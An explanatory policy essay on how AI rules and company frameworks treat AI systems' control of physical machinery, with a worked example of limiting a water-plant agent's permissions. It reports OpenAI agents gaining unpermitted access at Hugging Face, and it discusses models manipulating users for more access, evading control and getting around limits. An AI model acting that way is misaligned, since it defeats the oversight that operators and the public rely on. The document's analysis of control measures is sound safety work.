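The Act's other set of duties covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Neither the classification nor the duties depend on whether the model has access to machinery.

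Training compute is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to physical control. A common rule of thumb is:

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of training data

Training a robot-control model with 2 billion parameters on a trillion pieces of data would take about 6 × (2 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²² calculations. That is roughly 1/830 of the threshold, and the total would be the same even if the model ran on a million robots.

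Regulators can also designate a model below the threshold. The criteria include the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, so access to physical systems could be one factor in the decision.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. It names four systemic risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Among the sources of such risks, it lists the ability to control physical systems as a capability and access to physical systems, including critical infrastructure, as an affordance. A model that could run a power station therefore has the capability even if nobody has connected it to one.

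This is the clearest recognition of physical control in any of the rules for models. Its practical weakness is that the developer has to assess the risk, even though a customer may decide which systems the model can access. A developer can limit the tools in its own products and set terms for others, but may not know that a customer has connected the model to a pump.

Schuett suggests defining the scope of AI laws by combining several elements, because any single one covers too much or too little. His examples include physical interaction and automated decision-making, the second of which excludes systems that only make suggestions. A law could cover only systems that act on the physical environment, decide without human involvement and operate in the water supply. It would include an autonomous pump controller but exclude a vending machine and a program that only advises engineers. An agent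 that gained access to the pumps without permission would still fall outside the law, unless the law also covered unintended uses.

### What the companies' thresholds measure

The largest AI developers also have their own safety policies. Typically, a company identifies dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each and promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches it.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The company said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face intrusion. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research. It also covers the risk that a model could reason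 and act stealthily enough to undermine human control. Anthropic's policy in 2025 concentrated on CBRN weapons and AI research.

None of these versions has a threshold for physical control, such as the number of machines a model controls or the harm it could do through them. None has an equivalent of the efficacy levels that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use for agents. The nearest category is cybersecurity, because a model that can break into well-defended systems might reach industrial controls. But that threshold measures a model's ability to gain access, so a power company could give a weaker model control of its breakers without triggering it.

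Companies measure related risks differently in their thresholds for AI research. Stix and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 threshold, the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher". A remote-only researcher needs no physical access to a laboratory, so this threshold excludes manual work. Google DeepMind's first threshold concerns whether people have used a model to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. One model could meet that threshold while an equally capable one did not, depending on how much their owners used them.

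Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026 addresses access more directly, with a risk category for sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Those assets could include a control room or a company's source code, and the category has no separate measure of physical control.

The emphasis on capabilities follows from the harms the companies consider. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes the usual path to a biological or chemical attack. The hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of a weapon, and the consequence is mass injury and death. A person does all the physical work, so safeguards on the model's output might prevent the attack, but denying the model access to machinery would not.

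### California's definition of catastrophe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state.

The law defines catastrophic risk by its physical and financial results. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The frontier model must also contribute materially to the harm in one of three ways:

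1. It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon.
2. Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

Physical control is therefore part of the harm the law describes, but not a category of its own. If a frontier model acting without supervision hacked into a power company and caused a blackout that killed 60 hospital patients, the incident would probably meet the law's definition, because the model carried out a cyberattack. If the company had instead given the model control of its breakers, and the model caused the same blackout and deaths by mistake, the incident would probably fall outside the definition. It would involve no weapon, cyberattack or evasion, and an honest mistake is not usually murder or assault.

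The financial loss from a blackout might not qualify either, because the law counts damage to or loss of property, and many of a blackout's costs are lost working hours and sales. The law also does not cover the Lion Air crash, which killed 189 people, because MCAS was not a frontier model.

The reporting rules are somewhat broader and include a loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. It is less clear whether a mistaken command counts as loss of control. Stix and colleagues found that experts and governments use the phrase in incompatible ways. Some definitions require that people have no clear way to regain control, while the one in the EU's Code does not necessarily require this.

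SB 53 regulates frontier developers, so it should not be expected to replace aviation or electricity regulation. Its narrow scope also spares small developers from heavy obligations. But a company that checks only whether its model poses a catastrophic risk under SB 53 could overlook the risks of physical control that the model has been legitimately given.

### Apollo Research's case for limiting access

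Stix and colleagues would reduce the risk of losing control by limiting where people deploy AI and what it can reach. They give three reasons for not relying on capability thresholds for now:

- Researchers disagree about which capabilities are necessary for a serious loss of control.
- They also disagree about what those capabilities consist of. For example, some think that a model must be able to copy itself before it could survive and spread on its own, and others do not.
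- Nobody knows how capable a model must be before the danger becomes realistic.

Capabilities can also combine. A model just below the thresholds for both hacking and deception might be more dangerous than a model just above only one of them, but separate thresholds would flag only the second model.

The alternative has three parts. The *deployment context* is the environment together with the task. Transcribing old documents for an army and helping it select targets both happen in a military environment, but only the second is a high-stakes task. *Affordances* are the model's means of acting in that context, such as internet access. *Permissions* are what it is authorised to do with them. For example, a model might be able to reach and read a social media site but have no permission to post.

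Stix and colleagues regard a context as high-stakes if a malfunction could cause severe harm and spread before people could stop it. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself. For some contexts, including direct control of nuclear weapons, they recommend against any deployment, whatever its benefits or safeguards.

They also estimate the cost of published scenarios, and their method shows how much depends on what the AI controls. In one scenario, AI systems that manage energy demand cause months of blackouts. The estimate assumes that 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the EU and the United States goes unmet for three months:

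low estimate = 82 million megawatt-hours × $10,000 = $0.82 trillion

high estimate = 246 million megawatt-hours × $15,000 = $3.69 trillion

(Their report gives the low figure in billions, evidently by mistake.) Neither calculation has a term for the system's intelligence. Intelligence might affect whether the blackouts happen and how long they last, but the cost of a given blackout depends on the lost electricity.

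### An agent that runs a water plant

Suppose a town wants an AI agent to fill its water tank when electricity is cheap. This is a high-stakes deployment because the agent would operate pumps in critical infrastructure. The stakes would not be high if the agent only wrote the water plant's monthly newsletter on a separate computer.

The town can then go through everything the agent might use.

| Affordance | Does the task need it? | Permission |
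|---|---|---|
| Tank level and electricity prices | Yes | Read only |
| Pump controls | Yes | Keep the level between 3 and 5 metres |
| Chlorine dosing | No | None |
| Running its own code | No | None |
| Open internet | No, if another system supplies prices | None |
| Messages to staff | Yes, for reporting faults | Fixed forms only |

Stix and colleagues warn that advanced systems could manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access. A fixed form with a fault code and a meter reading gives the agent little opportunity to persuade anyone. It also makes it harder for the agent to explain an unusual fault, so the town might prefer free text for messages that a trained engineer reads.

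The lower limit on the water level gives staff time to respond. Suppose that the tank has a floor area of 200 square metres and the town uses 100 cubic metres an hour. If the agent wrongly stops the pumps when the tank is at its 3-metre limit, then:

time until empty = 200 × 3 ÷ 100 = 6 hours

With a 1-metre limit, the agent could save more money by waiting longer for cheap electricity, but the town would have only two hours, and an engineer might not arrive in time. This calculation is the same whether the agent is a simple program or the most capable model available.

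The limit must be set somewhere the agent cannot change it, such as in the pump's own controller. The town should also keep a way to run the pumps without AI, as CISA and its partner agencies recommend in their guidance. Stix and colleagues recommend reviewing all such limits at set intervals and whenever the risk changes.

### Why capability still matters

The town's table describes the agent's access on the first day. Six months later, an engineer might add internet access so that the agent can check the weather, and a manager might let it order chemicals. Stix and colleagues expect the pressure to expand access to grow as models become more useful. They doubt that society will, in the long run, be willing to keep access as limited as they recommend.

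A developer faces a much larger problem. If 10,000 companies use its model and 1% of them each year give the model access that careful reviewers would have refused, there are 100 unsafe deployments a year. The developer might not know about any of them. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, it cannot withdraw the copies. If it adds safeguards before release because the model crossed a threshold, they can reach all 10,000 companies, though someone with a downloaded copy may be able to remove them.

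A capable system might also gain access on its own, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A test of the agents' hacking skills would have given some warning that a list of the tools they were granted could not. Stix and colleagues accept that future systems may get around limits in ways that people cannot yet foresee.

A developer usually tests and licenses a model once, and its customers then deploy it in thousands of settings. If 10 of a model's 10,000 customers run infrastructure, rules strict enough for them would burden the 9,990 others, and rules that suit the majority could be much too weak for a power grid. The developer also cannot test every valve and network its customers might connect to the model. Chin observes that risk management after a model leaves its developer is less mature than the testing of the model itself, which makes it harder to rely on customers to manage these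 risks.

Capability thresholds also don't protect against a weak model that controls powerful machinery. A learned controller with no general abilities might never approach any company's threshold but could still drain a reservoir.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* suggests a compromise for organisations that deploy agents, which is to divide an agent's possible actions into categories, such as making payments, running code and changing system settings, and attach controls to each. The controls depend on what the agent can do after deployment, so adding a payment tool would bring in the controls for payments. However, none of the categories is specifically for operating machinery, so a command to a pump would have to count as the use of a software interface, the same category as sending code to a remote repository.

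The two approaches work better together because the strength of an access limit can depend on the model it is meant to contain. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed an industrial test range that an earlier version had failed. If an operator replaced the earlier version with the newer one and kept the same permissions, the same network barrier could be less secure. Operators should therefore retest their barriers whenever they install a more capable model. Physical limits, such as a spring-loaded relief valve or the limits on rob” hardware that RAND proposes, don't need retesting when the model changes.

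The frameworks differ most in whether they consider a system's machinery, its abilities or both.

| Framework | What it measures | Where physical control enters | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Severity, exposure and controllability of a fault in a vehicle | Through the harm a fault could do and people's ability to prevent it | Perception errors without an electronic fault; many cars failing together |
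| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | The system's purpose and the danger if it fails | Safety components of infrastructure and products | Growth in the number of identical systems; perhaps some ordinary controllers |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, general-purpose models | Model capabilities, with training compute as a first test | As a capability and an affordance that developers should consider | Small models with powerful machinery; connections that developers do not know about |
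| Company policies | Mostly dangerous capabilities | Mainly through cyberattacks; Anthropic's 2026 policy also considers access to sensitive assets | Weaker models that operators put in charge of machinery |
| SB 53 | Deaths, serious injuries and property damage linked to certain actions by frontier models | In the harm, and in some of the actions that cause it | Probably mistakes made with granted access; all smaller models |
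| Stix and colleagues | Deployment context, affordances and permissions | Directly, through the machinery a system can reach and what it may do with it | Access that a system obtains in ways nobody foresaw |
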